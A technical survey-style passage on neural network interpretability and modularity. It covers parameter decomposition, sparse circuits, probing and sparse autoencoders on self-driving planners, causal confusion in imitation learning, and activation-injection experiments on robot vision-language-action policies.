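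Well-separated groups of neurons may still not do anything distinct. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by disabling groups and measuring the loss of accuracy. They divided small image classifiers into 16 clusters and large ones into 32, split each cluster by layer, and compared every resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

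Unusually important groups turned up more often than chance predicts, but the typical group was not important in every network. The average score corresponds to about 1.5 times the damage from disabling a random group in VGG-16, a large photograph classifier, and about 0.5 times in a smaller network of the same family. Members of a group tended to respond to related visual patterns, since a single artificial image could often excite the whole group strongly. The groups did not specialise by class, such as cats or lorries. The method doesn't reveal what a group computes, and Hod and colleagues present it as a way to choose which groups deserve closer study.

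### Searching for the weights a function needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from functions instead of connections. A person names a function, such as addition, and an algorithm searches for the weights that perform it. The network's weights stay fixed. For each weight i, the algorithm learns a number lᵢ that sets the probability of keeping that weight, starting at 90%. It minimises

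error on the named function + α Σ lᵢ

The second term pushes every probability down, so a weight's probability stays high only if removing the weight would hurt performance. At the end, the algorithm keeps each weight whose probability exceeds one half and deletes the rest, leaving a mask that marks one module.

In one study, networks used different weights for different functions but did not reuse the same weights when one function came up twice. A network that could add or multiply two numbers used partly separate weights for the two operations, especially in its middle layers. Another network, which received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, learned addition twice instead of using one adder for both sums. Deleting the weights needed for a + b cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on c + d stayed at 94%. A recurrent network also learned addition twice,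 with accuracies of 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d after the same deletion.

A network that adds two pairs of numbers with separate weights has one module if we count by function but two if we count by weights. One proposed explanation for the duplication is that sharing an adder requires the network to route either pair to it, and ordinary networks have no separate mechanism for routing. Driving networks may duplicate functions in the same way. Their convolutional layers reuse the same weights across the whole image by design, but later layers have no such constraint and could learn separate weights for yielding to traffic from the left and from the right.

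A test with written commands such as "jump twice" gives evidence on whether networks learn rules or large collections of habits. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on the full range of commands, then searched for the weights needed for a restricted set that still illustrated every rule. If the networks had learned the rules, those weights should have handled the remaining commands too. The weights did much worse on those commands, so the networks were using extra weights for particular combinations. In one case the search had removed almost half of the final-layer weights for the output "jump".

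In image classifiers, the masks also identified weights that served a single class. Without the aeroplane weights, the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues found that groups of neurons don't specialise by class, but they disabled whole neurons, while the masks removed individual weights. A neuron can serve several classes through different weights, so the two findings can both be true. The masks also come from a search aimed at one class, and the main experiments have no control like the shuffled networks to show how much separation the search would find by chance.

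### Splitting the weights into a sum

Parameter decomposition requires neither a number of groups nor a list of functions. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and write it as a sum of components, each as long as θ itself:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

A component can spread over many neurons and layers, and one weight can belong partly to several components. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) trains the components with three losses. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original network's weights, θ, and the sum of the components. For the minimality loss, APD estimates which components matter most for a given input, runs the network with only those, and penalises any change in the output. The simplicity loss penalises components whose weight matrices have high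 rank, meaning that they handle many independent directions at once.

The six-unit network from the previous section shows how this differs from clustering. The network could be split into two components that add up to the whole, one with the lane unit's links, including its cross-link to the brake, and the other with the obstacle unit's links. When no obstacle is present, the second component can be dropped without changing the output. This split has two parts however strong the cross-links are, whereas the n-cut gets worse as their strength e grows. But the method depends on the parts being idle at different times. If a driving network holds its lane and regulates its speed on every frame, the minimality loss does not favour separating those two functions.

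*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced APD with SPD, a method that needs less compute and is more reliable. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. Two reconstruction losses penalise any resulting change in the output, one with every layer randomised and one with a single layer randomised at a time. If a subcomponent has g = 0, the output must therefore stay the same when that subcomponent is multiplied by any number from 0 to 1. A faithfulness loss keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights, and an importance loss, Σ|g|ᵖ, pushes every g towards zero.

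Both teams tested their methods on toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. The simplest network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. It uses a separate column of weights for each input, so it should have five components. Another network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons.

| Toy network | Expected parts | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
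| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | 5 | 5, about 11% too small | 5 |
| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | 40 | 40, about 6% too small | 40 |
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions, with an extra layer that copies its input | 5, plus the copying layer | not recovered | 5, plus 2 subcomponents for the copying layer |
| 100 functions on 50 neurons, input weights | 100 | 100, some partly mixed | 100 |
| The same network, output weights | unclear beforehand | 100 | 50 subcomponents that act as one part |

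SPD started with 20 subcomponents in the first network and shrank 15 of them to almost nothing, so it can find the number of parts without being given it. The last row is less encouraging because the count changed with the method. The researchers had concluded from APD that the output weights contained 100 parts, but they concluded from SPD that there was only one and blamed the earlier answer on a badly chosen setting. SPD is also sensitive to its settings, and when the importance loss had too much weight, it split the single part into roughly one piece per function. The researchers could recognise the right setting because they had a good idea of the answer, but nobody has that for a driving network.

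*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) took the approach beyond toy networks, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a complete language model with 67 million parameters. The 2026 version, VPD, has five losses. One measures reconstruction under random reductions. For another, VPD searches for the combination of reductions that damages the output most. A frequency loss discourages subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because these may combine several mechanisms. The other two are an importance loss and a penalty on any part of the original weights that the subcomponents fail to capture.

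Of the 38,912 subcomponents the team provided, 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at any one position in a text. The team could interpret many of the subcomponents and rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emotion words. But when the model ran with only the subcomponents rated above zero in importance, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. When the team searched for damaging reductions, the output stayed partly coherent with a 20-step search but collapsed with 160 steps. The team argues that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack.

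Even 205 active pieces form 20,910 pairs, so Dai's concern about interactions remains. None of these papers decomposes a driving network or robot policy. If those networks had the language model's ratio of live subcomponents to decomposed weights, NVIDIA's PilotNet would have about 90 live subcomponents and the robot policy π0 would have more than a million. These estimates are only rough orders of magnitude, since a language model's ratio may not hold for vision or movement.

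### Training for separate groups

The eigenvalues from spectral clustering could be the simple quantity that Filan hoped to reward during training. A network with k separate pieces has k zero eigenvalues, so lowering the k-th smallest eigenvalue should push a network towards k pieces.

Filan and his co-authors tried training a small digit classifier to divide into modules, measured by its n-cut, which is lower when the groups are more separate. Without pruning, the n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93 with no loss of accuracy. But copies of the same networks with shuffled weights scored 8.14, so the method had mainly changed the sizes of the weights rather than arranging them into groups. With pruning, the n-cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, below that of the shuffled copies, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. The error rate therefore rose by more than half, though the paper describes the loss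 of accuracy as small.

A method that needed less computation worked better. Before training, the team assigned each neuron to one of ten groups, weakened the links between groups and strengthened those within them. After training and pruning, the larger digit classifiers had an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, with accuracy almost unchanged at 98.3%. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks, and it doesn't provide a description of what the groups do.

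### Steering with 19 neurons

The best-known attempt to train a driving network with few parts is the neural circuit policy, which Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues introduced in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020). A convolutional network reduces the camera image to 32 features, and a controller with 19 neurons turns these into a steering command. Grosu's *Neural circuit policies* reports 253 connections, about a quarter of the number there would be if every neuron received every feature and every neuron's output.

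The wiring imitates the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. According to *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), the features feed a layer of interneurons, which exchange signals in loops with the command neurons that drive the motor neurons. Each neuron follows a differential equation, so its state depends on recent images as well as the current one.

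Synced (2020) reports that the small controller had training and test errors comparable to those of a larger convolutional network and two standard recurrent controllers. The complete system was 63 times smaller than the convolutional network, and its controller was 970 times sparser than the LSTM, one of the recurrent controllers, and 241 times sparser than the other. In MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, the developers also say that their system copes much better with noisy images.

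Later results also suggest that a small controller is enough for steering. *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2025) compares several controllers on a simulated racing task in which the network picks one of a fixed set of steering actions. All of them reached about 80% accuracy, and the best, a circuit-style design, reached 80.72%. However, the scores may be similar because the test is too coarse to separate the controllers. Accuracy at picking actions is also weaker evidence than performance in closed-loop driving.

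AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) quotes Hasani's claim that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". That is plausible for the controller's 19 neurons, but their inputs are 32 numbers from a convolutional network that nobody has interpreted. If the car drifts towards the kerb, an engineer might trace the steering command back and find that the controller responded normally to an unusual value of feature 14, one of those 32 numbers. The fault then probably lies in the vision part, but she can't tell what went wrong there unless someone has worked out what feature 14 means.

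Hasani also reported that the network attends to the kerbside and the horizon. This shows which parts of the image influence the steering, but not what each feature represents. That may be enough for lane keeping, where the relevant facts are the shape of the road and the car's position on it. But a network with 19 readable control neurons could still make the mistakes of the Tempe crash in its uninterpreted vision part. The design is useful for checking how the controller reacts to its inputs, but not for explaining a decision all the way from camera to steering wheel.

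### Measuring and assigning roles in a policy

*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) offers a way to test claims about single control neurons. It fits decision trees that relate a neuron's response to the state of the car or robot through yes-or-no conditions. A path through a tree might be "right of the lane centre and pointing left". To assess how cleanly the neurons divide the work, it measures how concentrated each neuron's decisions are, how much information its activity shares with the conditions, and how modular the division is.

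One neuron in a neural circuit policy provided finer control when the car was to the right of the lane centre. The researchers removed neurons according to the trees' interpretation and recorded how the driving changed, which gives a causal test of the descriptions. They also applied the method to simulated walking and found gaits associated with failures such as flipping forward.

Lane following suits this approach because the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error describe most of what matters. The tree can only use conditions that the researchers can measure. For a busy junction, they would need to list everything relevant about the other road users, and a neuron that responds to something missing from the list would look disordered even if its role were simple.

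A network's designers can also assign the modules themselves. Seong and Shim (2024), in *Self-Supervised Interpretable End-to-End Learning via Latent Functional Modularity*, built MoNet, a network with three parts for a small robot car that drives through corridors:

- perception: z = P(o)
- planning: h = Q(z)
- control: a = R(z, h)

Here o is the camera image and a local map, z is a set of latent features, h is a latent decision and a is the steering and throttle command. The whole network learns by imitating human driving. An extra loss trains the planning part to make similar decisions in similar situations and different decisions in different ones, so the data needs no labels such as "turn left" or "go straight". MoNet scored 7% to 28% higher than the comparison networks on task specificity, a measure of how well a network's behaviour fits the task.

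A separate classifier translates the planner's decision, h, into a readable intention and estimates its uncertainty. The classifier only reads h, so it doesn't affect driving, but it also can't guarantee that the car acts on the displayed intention. The controller also receives z directly, so the car could turn left mainly because of information that bypassed the planner. Engineers could test this by replacing h with its value from a left turn and seeing whether the car turns left. MoNet has three modules because its designers chose three, and each module still works with latent features.

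### Networks with few connections

The most readable parts so far come from language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

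The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Freezing every node outside a circuit at its average value left task performance intact, while removing the circuit severely harmed it.

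Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a failure. The model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit therefore passes all four parts of the working test for legibility.

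These circuits have more connections to the rest of the model than the diagrams suggest. The parts that close strings have 41 such connections, of which the task uses 9. The main parts of the bracket-counting circuit alone have 283. The team chose three circuits to explain by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes a network's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, but the team had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability. That increase would be prohibitive in a car, which has to run its network many times a second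 on its onboard computer.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Someone would still have to combine these explanations to explain a decision.

Gao and colleagues suggest a way to avoid the extra computation needed to run a sparse model. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, along with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second edit, to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. In a car, the ordinary network could drive while engineers studied the sparse one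 in the laboratory, if the translations were accurate enough to trust.

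## Do driving networks form their own detectors for lanes and obstacles?

A network trained only to imitate steering never receives labels such as "lane" or "car". It may still develop detectors for these objects, because human drivers follow lanes and steer around cars. NVIDIA's engineers looked for signs of such detectors in PilotNet with a saliency map, an image that marks the pixels thought to influence the output most.

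### The pixels that steer PilotNet

PilotNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the image. The method in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* uses only these grids:

1. Average the feature maps in each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
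2. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the one before it.
3. Multiply the two grids point by point, so that a place stays bright only if both layers are active there.
4. Repeat with each earlier layer until the grid is as large as the camera image, then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

The resulting map highlighted lane lines and the bottoms of cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a road without lane paint, it highlighted the parked cars along the edge. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the team believed the training data contained nothing like it.

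To check that these pixels control the steering, the team took every region above a brightness threshold, widened it by 30 pixels and shifted it sideways while the rest of the image stayed in place. Then they shifted only the background, and finally the whole image. They measured the median change in steering output over 200 images. Shifting the salient regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

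PilotNet's steering therefore depends on the highlighted regions, but the saliency map doesn't show which parts of the network detect them. Averaging the feature maps hides which map responded, so an engineer can't tell whether a lane line and a car bumper activated the same map or different ones. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) points out that the method also ignores the fully connected layers. Replacing the weights in those layers with random numbers would make the car steer wildly, but the saliency map wouldn't change.

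It is also unclear how PilotNet uses a highlighted car to steer. It may use a row of parked cars to find the edge of the road, as it would a kerb, without treating them as obstacles. The shift test can't distinguish these possibilities because it moved all the salient objects together. Moving a single car into the lane would be more informative.

In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) trained a network to produce sparse, localised feature maps. They report fewer infractions in the CARLA driving simulator. The maps show more clearly which pixels are relevant, but not what the network computes from them.

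### Reading other vehicles from the activations

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probes three models: one trained by imitation, one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and SMART, which forecasts the paths of many vehicles at once. All three receive data about vehicles and roads instead of camera images, so they have to work out where a car is going but don't have to detect it.

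The probes predicted which square of an 8-by-8 grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They worked better on the models' early and late attention layers than on the raw inputs, although most of the gain came from simple cases such as vehicles driving straight. Each square is 12.5 metres across, wider than three typical lanes, so the probes give little information about lane position.

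With more training data, the imitation and reinforcement-learning models represented nearby vehicles better relative to distant ones, but they did not clearly separate approaching vehicles from receding ones. Before collisions, the probe's signal concentrated around the dangerous vehicle only in the last second, too late to avoid the collision.

Jeon and colleagues then changed the forecasts inside the models. They took a vehicle's early-layer activations g and added the direction that the probe associates with a chosen square:

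g′ = g + (α/|S|) Σ wₛ

Here wₛ is the direction for that square at forecast time s, S is the set of forecast times, and α sets the strength of the change. In some cases the change made the other vehicle's forecast path cross the car's own, and in others it corrected a wrong forecast. A second probe, on a later layer, read out the car's plan, which changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning model and 40 of 64 for SMART. This suggests that the models use their forecasts to plan, though the evidence comes from a probe's reading of the plan, not from the car's movement.

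In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) probed small models that answer questions about images, including one tuned for driving. They used simulated street scenes that differed in only one detail. The probes could detect whether an object was present from the middle layers of the vision part through the last layer of the language part. Presence became harder to detect as the object moved further away. No layer had a consistent linear code for the direction the object faced, although at short range the probes could sometimes recover it from the spatial layout of the vision features.

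These results suggest that latent features may leave out where a pedestrian is looking, as a pipeline's 3D boxes do, or at least may not encode it in an easily readable form. The models also sometimes answered wrongly even when a probe could read the right answer from their activations.

Probes can also be used to warn of failures. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) probed the vehicle, map and planning features of UniAD and two similar networks during simulated driving. For DriveTransformer, one of the three, the probe scored a frame from the two seconds before a failure higher than an ordinary frame 83% of the time. A monitor that tracked changes in the car's plans and controls did so 72% of the time. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 5% of ordinary frames, each method caught only about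 half of the failures. These networks have built-in parts for vehicles and maps, so their features are not evidence that detectors form on their own.

### Features for red lights and cars ahead

Two studies from 2026 trained sparse autoencoders on planners that propose or look up many paths, score them and choose the best. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner that receives one front-camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a route instruction (left, right or straight). They analysed the activations just before the planner proposes its paths.

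Features that tended to be active together formed four groups. The researchers could use the most active group to identify the instruction (left, right or straight) with 98.3% accuracy. But the planner receives that instruction as an input, so this result mainly shows that the instruction is still present in the last layer. Of the two groups for driving straight, one corresponded to slow scenes and the other to fast scenes, and the planner also receives past speed as an input. When the researchers varied the inputs separately, the instruction and past motion together accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The image accounted for 14% by itself and another 19% in combination with the other inputs.

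To isolate the effect of the image, the researchers edited it and left everything else unchanged. In one scene, turning green traffic lights red changed the plan from driving on to stopping, and also changed a small set of features. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. The researchers then tested whether directly increasing the features that responded to such edits would cause braking. The direction of the effect matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, or about 3% of the variance. The planner clearly reacts to red lights, but these features explain little of how that reaction leads to braking.

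Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, studied two existing planners, GTRS and iPad, at the layer just before scoring. GTRS predicts separate scores for collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and other rules. They found groups of features for junctions and lane markings, for following another vehicle and for straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead, with different sensitivities to its distance, type and colour. These features had a much stronger influence on the collision scores for paths that would probably hit that car.

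Switching off three other features raised the overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593. The original planner, without the autoencoder inserted, scored 0.524. With these features off, the planner stayed on the road more often but made less progress, so it seems to have become more cautious. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the features because they influenced many scores at once, and did not establish what the features represent.

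Neither study shows that driving data alone produces such detectors. Gagvani and colleagues used a pretrained vision model and added depth prediction as an auxiliary task. GTRS learned from scores that depend on lanes and traffic lights, so its training targets contained information about both.

### Does a pedestrian change the plan?

If a planner has a useful pedestrian detector, removing a pedestrian from its path should change its plan. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six released driving policies. They erased a pedestrian from real camera images, or kept the pedestrian and darkened the images to resemble night. A separate detector found the pedestrian in all the originals, 8.5% of the erased versions and 89.9% of the darkened ones.

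Darkening the image moved every policy's plan further than erasing the pedestrian did. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of that person. The policy counted as avoiding the pedestrian if the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance, which happened in 15 of these cases (1.9%).

These are open-loop results, and a policy that ignores a pedestrian in one frame might still brake a moment later. Many of the cases also paired an image recorded from a stationary car with an artificial speed of 4 or 8 metres per second. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer safe behaviour from a readable feature. Yang and colleagues did not look inside the policies, which may have failed to detect the pedestrian or failed to use the detection.

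### Braking because the brake light is on

An accurate detector can also lead a network to the wrong decision. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns from images that include the dashboard, and another learns from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings. On the road, the network trained without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only when the light is on, which happens only when the car is already braking.

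Suppose the recordings have ten frames per second, the driver brakes for three seconds in every minute, and the light shows whether the brake was on one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" fails on two of the 600 frames in each minute, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. It is 99.7% accurate on the recordings, but a car that follows it never starts to brake.

The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues ran tests on simple control tasks and Atari games. They gave some networks the previous action as an extra input, which in Pong appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. The network that received the number predicted the demonstrator's moves on new recordings better than the network without it, but earned lower rewards when it played.

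They also cite driving results that Dequan Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrated actions better than one that did not, but it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. This fits the same explanation, though the comparison doesn't show which part of the history caused the worse driving.

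The remedy is to experiment with what the policy may use. De Haan and colleagues describe each observation by n separate factors, X₁ to Xₙ, and use a mask G of zeros and ones to switch factors off. A single network f learns to act under randomly chosen masks:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

The symbol ⊙ means that each factor is multiplied by its entry in the mask. The researchers then run the policy under different masks and record the total reward of each run. In the car example, policies that rely on the light would fail to brake and receive little reward. The 30 factors used for Pong allow over a billion masks, so the researchers fit a linear formula that estimates each factor's contribution from a limited number of runs. Alternatively, they ask an expert what to do in situations where the masked policies disagree.

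In the two control tasks, the method found the true causes within tens of runs. In Pong and one other game, it matched a policy that had never received the misleading number, but asking the expert did not work on the Atari games. A car would need a simulator for the trial runs, since some masks would make it crash. The method also needs factors that are already separate, and performance fell when the researchers deliberately mixed them in one control task. To work on camera images, it would therefore need the kind of decomposition that researchers are still trying to find with autoencoders.

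*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the narrower problem of policies that copy their previous action, using a method that needs only recordings. In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), Huang, Qu and colleagues called causal confusion the most significant factor in closed-loop performance. They replaced much of the human path in the training target with lane centrelines, and their network drove much better in simulation than the same design trained by pure imitation. The centrelines also give the network extra information about the road, so less confusion may not explain all of the improvement. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes such shortcuts as an open challenge, and the planner BevAD attends to irrelevant landmarks.

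### Which of these parts are legible?

The brake-light detector would pass the working test for legibility. An engineer could name it, predict its output, confirm its effect by covering the light and, in a small enough network, check its weights. The resulting description would be correct and would show that the car brakes for the wrong reason, so a part can pass the test and still be unsafe.

The name of one car-ahead feature in GTRS describes what activates it, but doesn't predict that the feature also influences the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this influence to a correlation in the data, where a car close in front often means there is a junction or a traffic light. A planner that relies on this cue would lose it when its car is the first to reach a red light. A fuller description, "car ahead, also used as a sign of a traffic light", would predict more of the feature's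 effects.

None of the features in these camera-based planners passes every part of the test. The car-ahead features come closest, since researchers can name them and have measured effects that partly match the names. But the studies don't explain how earlier layers compute these features, so nobody can check the descriptions against the calculation. The studies also don't probe for the car's offset from the lane centre. The nearest evidence comes from a small neural circuit policy, in which one neuron gave finer control when the car was to the right of the centre.

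Causal evidence is weaker for driving than for robot arms. Grant and colleagues altered activations while robot policies carried out whole tasks, then recorded whether the arm succeeded. In the driving studies, Gagvani and colleagues altered single plans on recorded scenes, Jeon and colleagues used a probe to read the altered plans, and Motzkus and Bernhard scored altered paths on a benchmark based on recorded drives. A car replans several times a second, so a feature that adds braking to one plan may have no lasting effect once the next camera image arrives.

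## Do robot policies separate choosing a goal from making the movement?

Grant and colleagues tested whether the vision-language part of a robot policy such as π0.5 chooses the goal, such as putting the bowl on the plate, while the action expert works out how to move the arm. They studied six policies. Five are VLA models (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5) with 450 million to 7 billion parameters. The sixth, ACT, takes no instructions and served as a control.

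Policies fine-tuned on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, succeed more than 90% of the time, but they commonly fail when an object is moved. One of them puts a can of soup in a basket on command but misses if someone moves the basket five centimetres to the left. The policy may represent the goal but aim badly, or it may repeat a learned movement towards the basket's old position.

### Replaying one task during another

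Activation injection could help distinguish these explanations. On π0.5, the researchers saved the activations of the action expert's last two layers throughout a successful run of task A. They then ran the policy on task B, in a different scene and with B's instruction, and replaced the activations in those layers with the saved ones for all 50 action tokens at each matching time step. The policy kept receiving new camera images.

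If the copied activations encode a goal, the arm should head for whatever in the new scene fits that goal. If they encode a path, it should repeat the movement from task A.

To score a run, the researchers compared its commands with those from ordinary runs of both tasks. The cosine of two command vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. At each time step t they computed

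Δₜ = cos(injected run, task A) − cos(injected run, task B)

A step counts as overridden if Δₜ is above 0.05 and as not overridden if it is below −0.05. Steps in between are ties, which the main override rate excludes. For example, if 38 of 100 steps clearly match A, 2 clearly match B and 60 are ties, the main rate is 38/40, or 95%, although the arm clearly followed A in only 38% of steps. A second, tie-inclusive rate is the share of all steps with Δₜ above zero.

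| Model | Success at task B under injection | Override rate, ties excluded | Override rate, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (from gripper velocity) |

The right baseline for these rates is about 50%. When the team injected random activations of the same magnitude into π0.5, the movement was closer to task A's in 50% of one set of 50 runs and 45.5% of another set of 200. By that standard, the rates for SmolVLA and GR00T look close to chance. But SmolVLA's 52.1% averages 78.6% for injection into the action expert and 25.6% for injection into the vision-language part.

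GR00T's result is 57.0% for the commands sent to the arm but 6.7% for the gripper's velocity. Only 5.6% of the velocity comparisons were ties, so ties can't explain the gap. ACT was a poor control because injection at the chosen place left its commands bit-for-bit identical.

### How much the replay shows

The 99.6% for π0.5 is less surprising given that the researchers overwrote the output of the last two of the expert's 18 layers. Only the final conversion into commands comes after that, so the new camera image can no longer affect the movement. An appendix confirms this by showing that the injected run produces exactly the recorded action if it also starts from the same random noise as the recorded run. A policy whose earlier layers represented goals perfectly would give the same result. The experiment shows that the last layers encode a movement, as they must in any network that outputs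 one, but it doesn't rule out that the policy has a goal it could apply to a new scene.

For the same reason, it is unsurprising that injection overrode all 54 runs, whether the team had fine-tuned π0.5 on 1,693 demonstrations or 168.

Blending recorded and live activations is more informative, because the camera keeps some influence. When the recording made up a quarter of the blend, 4 of 35 runs followed task A and 19 still completed task B. At one half, 34 followed A and 3 completed B. The recorded activations therefore pull the movement towards A more strongly as their share grows, rather than triggering a stored movement only when the copy is complete.

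The team also played the recorded steps in random order, which lowered the override rate only from 100% to 87%. A high rate can therefore reflect the general direction of A's movement, even if the arm doesn't repeat that movement in sequence. In a stricter comparison of whole gripper paths, the injected run was closer to A in 91% and 86% of cases on two groups of LIBERO tasks, but in only 46% on long tasks. The researchers attribute the 46% to runs that ended early, which distort a comparison of path shapes.

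Comparisons between models are also uneven because the intervention was weaker in SmolVLA. The researchers could overwrite only part of what each of its layers passes on, and the rest still came from the live scene. They attribute SmolVLA's lower override rate to its design, which alternates layers from the two parts, but the weaker intervention could also explain it.

### Moving the object on a real arm

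The researchers repeated the test on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, after fine-tuning π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. They recorded the arm stacking blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl, then injected each recording while the arm was instructed to do the other task. The arm stacked blocks in all 26 runs and put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26. In the other eight, it first reached for the toy but failed to grip it. With no injection or a random one, it carried out the recorded task in 1 of 97 runs.

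Then they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. With the recorded activations injected, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs, where it closed its gripper on empty air or picked up another block if one was there. Without injection, the arm reached for the object in its new place. So the recorded activations are tied to the old position, but the policy as a whole can follow the object, at least over this distance, because it computes new activations from each camera image.

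In simulation, π0.5 depends more heavily on familiar positions. On a benchmark that moves the objects, its success falls from 92–98% to 8–38%. On one long task, it failed in 25 consecutive starting layouts, but succeeded in 23 of the 25 layouts on one side of that series and 20 of the 25 on the other. Grant and colleagues call the underlying mechanism a coordinate-bound motor program. Their experiments don't show whether the coordinates are fixed to the workspace or measured relative to the scene. The team suggests shifting the whole simulated world to find out, but did not try it.

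### Where is the goal?

The researchers conclude that the vision-language part selects the goal and the expert holds the coordinates. The contrast is clearest in SmolVLA, where injection into the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injection into the vision-language part usually made the arm stall until time ran out. Probes recovered 58% of the decodable information about the robot's state from the expert and 13% from the vision-language part. The evidence falls short of a double dissociation, because both injections reduced success at task B to zero.

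A better test removes the goal and then tries to restore it. The team replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of function words of the same length, and π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 runs, compared with 139 with the true instruction. They then averaged the difference between the activations under the true and meaningless instructions and added this single direction at an early layer of the vision-language part, which raised the number of successful runs to 113 of 150. Adding a random direction of the same size led to 6 successes, and adding a direction computed for another task led to 2.

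Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, although SmolVLA needed a different change at each word position. The edit did not work on OpenVLA-OFT, which runs images and words through a single network with no separate vision-language part. OpenVLA-OFT completed 8 of 30 runs with the edit and 6 of 30 without it.

This is good causal evidence about where the instruction has its effect, but weaker evidence about where the policy chooses a goal. The instruction enters π0.5 through the vision-language part, and the edit worked at layers 2 and 5 but not at 9 or 13. Editing so near the input is much like putting the missing words back. The edit also supplied a goal only when there was no competing instruction.

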